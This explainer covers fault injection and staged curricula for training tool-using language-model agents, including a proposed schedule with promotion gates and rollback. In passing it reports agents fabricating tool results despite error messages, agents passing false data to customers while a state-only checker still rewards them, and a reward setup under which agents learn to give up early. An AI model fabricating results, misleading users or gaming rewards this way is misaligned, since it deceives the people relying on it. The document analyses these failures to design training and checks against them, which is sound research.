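AgentChaos, a fault-injection tool that Tan, Sun and colleagues published in 2026, alters the replies an agent system receives from its language model. Its developers tested 65 fault settings on five agent systems. Truncated replies lowered success the most, and attempts to diagnose them were right only 4.3% of the time. Truncated and empty replies looked like valid output, so the systems passed them on to the next step. Server errors and timeouts were the most severe faults but did less harm than truncation, because the systems detected them and tried again.

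Those faults affected the model's replies, not the answers from its tools, and the losses depended heavily on the system. A coding system built as a fixed pipeline lost up to 49 points on average, while the only single agent with tools, which had a different test, lost less than one point. Duration also mattered, and success fell by as much as 62 points when a fault hit every call to the model.

Studies of tool faults disagree about whether explicit errors or silent ones do more damage.

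| Study and measure | Explicit errors or failed calls | Wrong or incomplete data |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentCheck* (2026), tests passed, average of five agents | 92% | 48% |
| *Bench2Robust*, tasks passed by an untrained model with 4 billion parameters | 6% to 15% | 21% to 34% |
| Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tasks recovered, six models | 59% to 60%, or 40% if a tool disappears | 60% |

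Part of the explanation may be how good the agent already is at retrying. Most of the agents in *AgentCheck* handled failed calls almost perfectly, so wrong data was harder for them. The small model in *Bench2Robust* coped badly with explicit errors, but it also faced a much harsher test, with a 40% chance of a fault on each call.

The measure of success also matters, because checking only the final state of the environment can miss an agent's mistakes. Kraishan found that agents treated a result as a problem in 91% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 59% of trials with a plausible wrong value (a silent fault). They also reported problems in 27% of trials where the call had worked. Silent faults hardly changed the recovery rate, because Kraishan counted a task as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a separate run without faults. An agent that only reads a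 wrong delivery date to a customer leaves the database correct, so the task still counts as recovered.

If the checker checks only the database, an agent that repeats false information to the customer still earns full reward, so training with silent faults may teach it to be careless. The checker therefore also has to check what the agent said. This matters for explicit errors too, since *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes invent a result even when they are shown the error message.

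An agent's steady state can vary between runs even without faults. In Kraishan's baseline, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. Measured against that rate, only the missing tool was clearly harmful, though every fault would have looked harmful compared with a single clean run.

#### Silent faults need a way to be caught

An agent can learn to check suspicious data only if checking can reveal the error. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline tool that reports a successful change to a reservation but leaves it as it was, which the agent can discover by looking up the reservation again. In 44 of the paper's experimental runs, the agent relied on a false result and also received evidence against it at some point. Only 17 of those runs provided the evidence before the agent first used the affected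 information.

The other 27 runs don't show that the agent ignored contrary evidence, although it might have been able to look for that evidence sooner. Training on a silent fault that no available tool could expose would penalise the agent for bad luck. Each silent fault therefore needs a second source that contradicts it, which the agent can consult before it acts. Repeating the faulty call often isn't enough. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) eliminated silent failures in a controlled test by verifying results, whereas methods without verification returned more plausible wrong answers.

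#### How long the fault lasts

How long a fault lasts determines what the agent should learn to do. In Sakib's mixture, 45% of faults were errors that could clear on the next call, and only 10% were outages that lasted the rest of the task. Iannillo and colleagues instead matched their mixture to the pattern of failures in public bug reports, using 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 projects. In theirs, 91% of faults were permanent and fewer than 1% were brief.

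An agent trained on the first mixture would mostly learn to retry, and one trained on the second would mostly learn to stop retrying. Permanent faults are probably overrepresented in the bug reports, as Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge, because people rarely report a problem that disappears by itself. A training mixture needs plenty of both transient and permanent faults, however common each is in deployment, so that the agent learns to tell them apart.

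Researchers can rank types of fault by how much each one lowers the success rate of the agent they are about to train. To measure this, they can freeze the agent and inject one type at a time. The ranking may change as the agent learns, so they would have to repeat the measurement between stages.

### Tasks with no way to succeed

Random faults can make a good decision look bad. If a tool fails and the agent retries, the retry may or may not work, and the agent gets the reward only if it does. *Bench2Robust* reduces this element of luck by setting in advance what each task requires. In one kind of task, the original tool is still usable and retrying can succeed. In another, that tool is blocked throughout and the agent has to use an alternative. In the last kind, every useful tool is blocked, so the agent should stop and hand the problem to a person.

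Their curriculum adds these in order over five phases. The first phase contains only tasks where retrying can work, with at most two random faults per attempt. The last phase allows up to five faults, and its tasks are 30% retry, 45% switch and 25% impossible. To reach the last phase, the agent must hand over more than half of the impossible tasks, take fewer than 15 turns on average, and do no worse on the tasks it can solve.

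On tasks it hadn't seen, the trained agent scored 6.3 points higher under faults than the untrained one, and it did no worse on tasks without faults. During training, it received a summary of which tools tended to recover and what could replace them, and the 6.3-point gain remained after the researchers took that summary away. They trained each model only once and didn't compare the five phases with a fixed mixture, so the gain doesn't show that the order of the phases helped.

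A promotion gate that counted impossible tasks as failures would hold back an agent even if faults had no effect on its ability to complete solvable tasks. Suppose a quarter of faulted tasks are impossible, and the agent succeeds on 60% of both clean tasks and solvable faulted ones. Its overall success rate under faults is then 45%, which is 15 points below its rate on clean tasks, and that gap would never close. Researchers therefore need to leave impossible tasks out of the gap and score them separately.

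Rewarding the agent for stopping is difficult too. The *Bench2Robust* researchers gave no reward for it because they feared that the agent would give up too early. Their concern is easy to illustrate. Suppose the agent can't yet tell which faulted tasks are impossible, and a correct stop earns as much as a completed task. If it always stops, its average reward equals the share of impossible tasks, q. If it always tries, its average reward is (1 − q) × p, where p is its success rate on solvable faulted tasks. Trying pays better only when

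q < p / (1 + p)

With a success rate of 20%, the limit on the share of impossible tasks is about 17%. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, the agent would get more reward by giving up whenever it met a fault. Impossible tasks should therefore be rare until the agent is good at the solvable ones. A smaller reward for stopping would also help.

### A proposed schedule

The following schedule is an untested proposal. It assumes a sandbox and 64 rollouts per task, the number Chen and colleagues give for their batches. From stage 1 onwards, 16 of the 64 rollouts have faults. That share stays fixed so that only the kind of fault changes from stage to stage. The training algorithm compares faulted rollouts only with one another.

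| Stage | Faults in each faulted rollout | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Complete the task |
| 1 | One explicit error that clears after one to three failed calls | Retry |
| 2 | One tool fails for the whole task, but another can replace it | Switch tools |
| 3 | One wrong or truncated answer that another tool can expose, or a change that takes effect but reports a timeout | Check before acting |
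| 4 | Two or three of the earlier faults together; one faulted task in ten is impossible | Combine these responses, or stop and report the problem |

The order of stages 1 to 3 is a starting guess. If the frozen agent handles wrong data better than a missing tool, researchers should swap those stages. In stage 4, none of the 16 faulted rollouts of an impossible task can succeed, so the algorithm never compares them with attempts that could.

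**Gate.** Every 20 training steps, researchers freeze the agent and test it on 400 tasks that it doesn't train on. It attempts each task four times without faults, four times with the current stage's faults, and four times with the next stage's. The faults move to the next stage when the agent meets two conditions in two tests in a row:

- Its success rate under the current faults is at least 80% of its clean success rate.
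- Its success rate under the next stage's faults is at least 15%.

The second condition is the floor. If tasks were equally hard, a 15% success rate would mean that all 16 faulted rollouts of a task fail only about 7% of the time. Only the floor applies in stage 0, and impossible tasks don't count towards either condition. With 2,048 training rollouts per step, the tests increase the total number of rollouts by about 12%.

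This gate would be too loose for live customers, but moving on too early in a sandbox only wastes computing time. If the agent stays above the floor for 100 steps without reaching 80%, researchers could reasonably try the next stage anyway. Even after training with faults, Meituan's 560-billion-parameter LongCat model scored 88.2 on τ²-Bench without faults and 67.1 with them, which is 76% of its clean score. Under a strict 80% rule, it might have stayed at an early stage indefinitely.

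Training with faults stops if the clean success rate falls more than five percentage points below its value at the start of the stage. With 1,600 clean attempts per test and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two tests has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a five-point drop would happen by chance about once in 400 comparisons. Training also stops if, for five consecutive training steps, more than 20% of rollouts contain the same call four times in a row, though this threshold is a guess.

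A shortage of learning signal shouldn't trigger an abort by itself. When Sakib gave rollouts a shared fault schedule, every rollout earned the same reward in more than half of the groups, but the agents trained this way still finished ahead of the others.

**Rollback.** Researchers save a checkpoint at each test. If the agent breaches an abort limit, they restore the last checkpoint that met the limits and resume with eight faulted rollouts per task instead of 16, because resuming without changes would probably repeat the problem. If the agent deteriorates again, they return to the previous stage and examine some of the failures by hand.

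Suppose the agent is in stage 1 and succeeds on 42% of clean tasks, 35% with the current faults and 18% with the next ones. It has kept 83% of its clean success and is above the floor, so a second result like this moves it to stage 2. Forty steps later, its clean success has fallen six points to 36%, so the faults stop and researchers restore the last good checkpoint. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the agent would still have been in stage 1, because its success with the current faults was seven points below its clean success.

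Researchers hold some faults out of both training and the gate, such as an expired login or an answer with one field missing, and save them for the final test. In that test, errors are also worded differently, and some failures last five calls, when those in training lasted at most three. Researchers run the test only once, on the agent trained with faults and on another trained for just as long without them. If the agent trained with faults scores ten points higher than the other on familiar faults but only one point higher on new ones, it has mostly learned the fault injector's patterns.

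Stage 3 includes the fault in which a change takes effect but returns a timeout. This fault is not in the held-out set because an agent that handles it badly could pay someone twice. Real incidents can supply new held-out faults after release. AWS advises teams to review their test scenarios every quarter and add failures found in production.

To test whether staging helps, researchers would train a second agent on the same faults in random order from the start. They would need several pairs of runs because results can vary between pairs. In Sakib's three pairs, one training method beat the other by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. If results varied as much here, about seven pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point benefit from staging. Detecting a 1.5-point benefit, the size Chen and colleagues measured, would take about 77 pairs.
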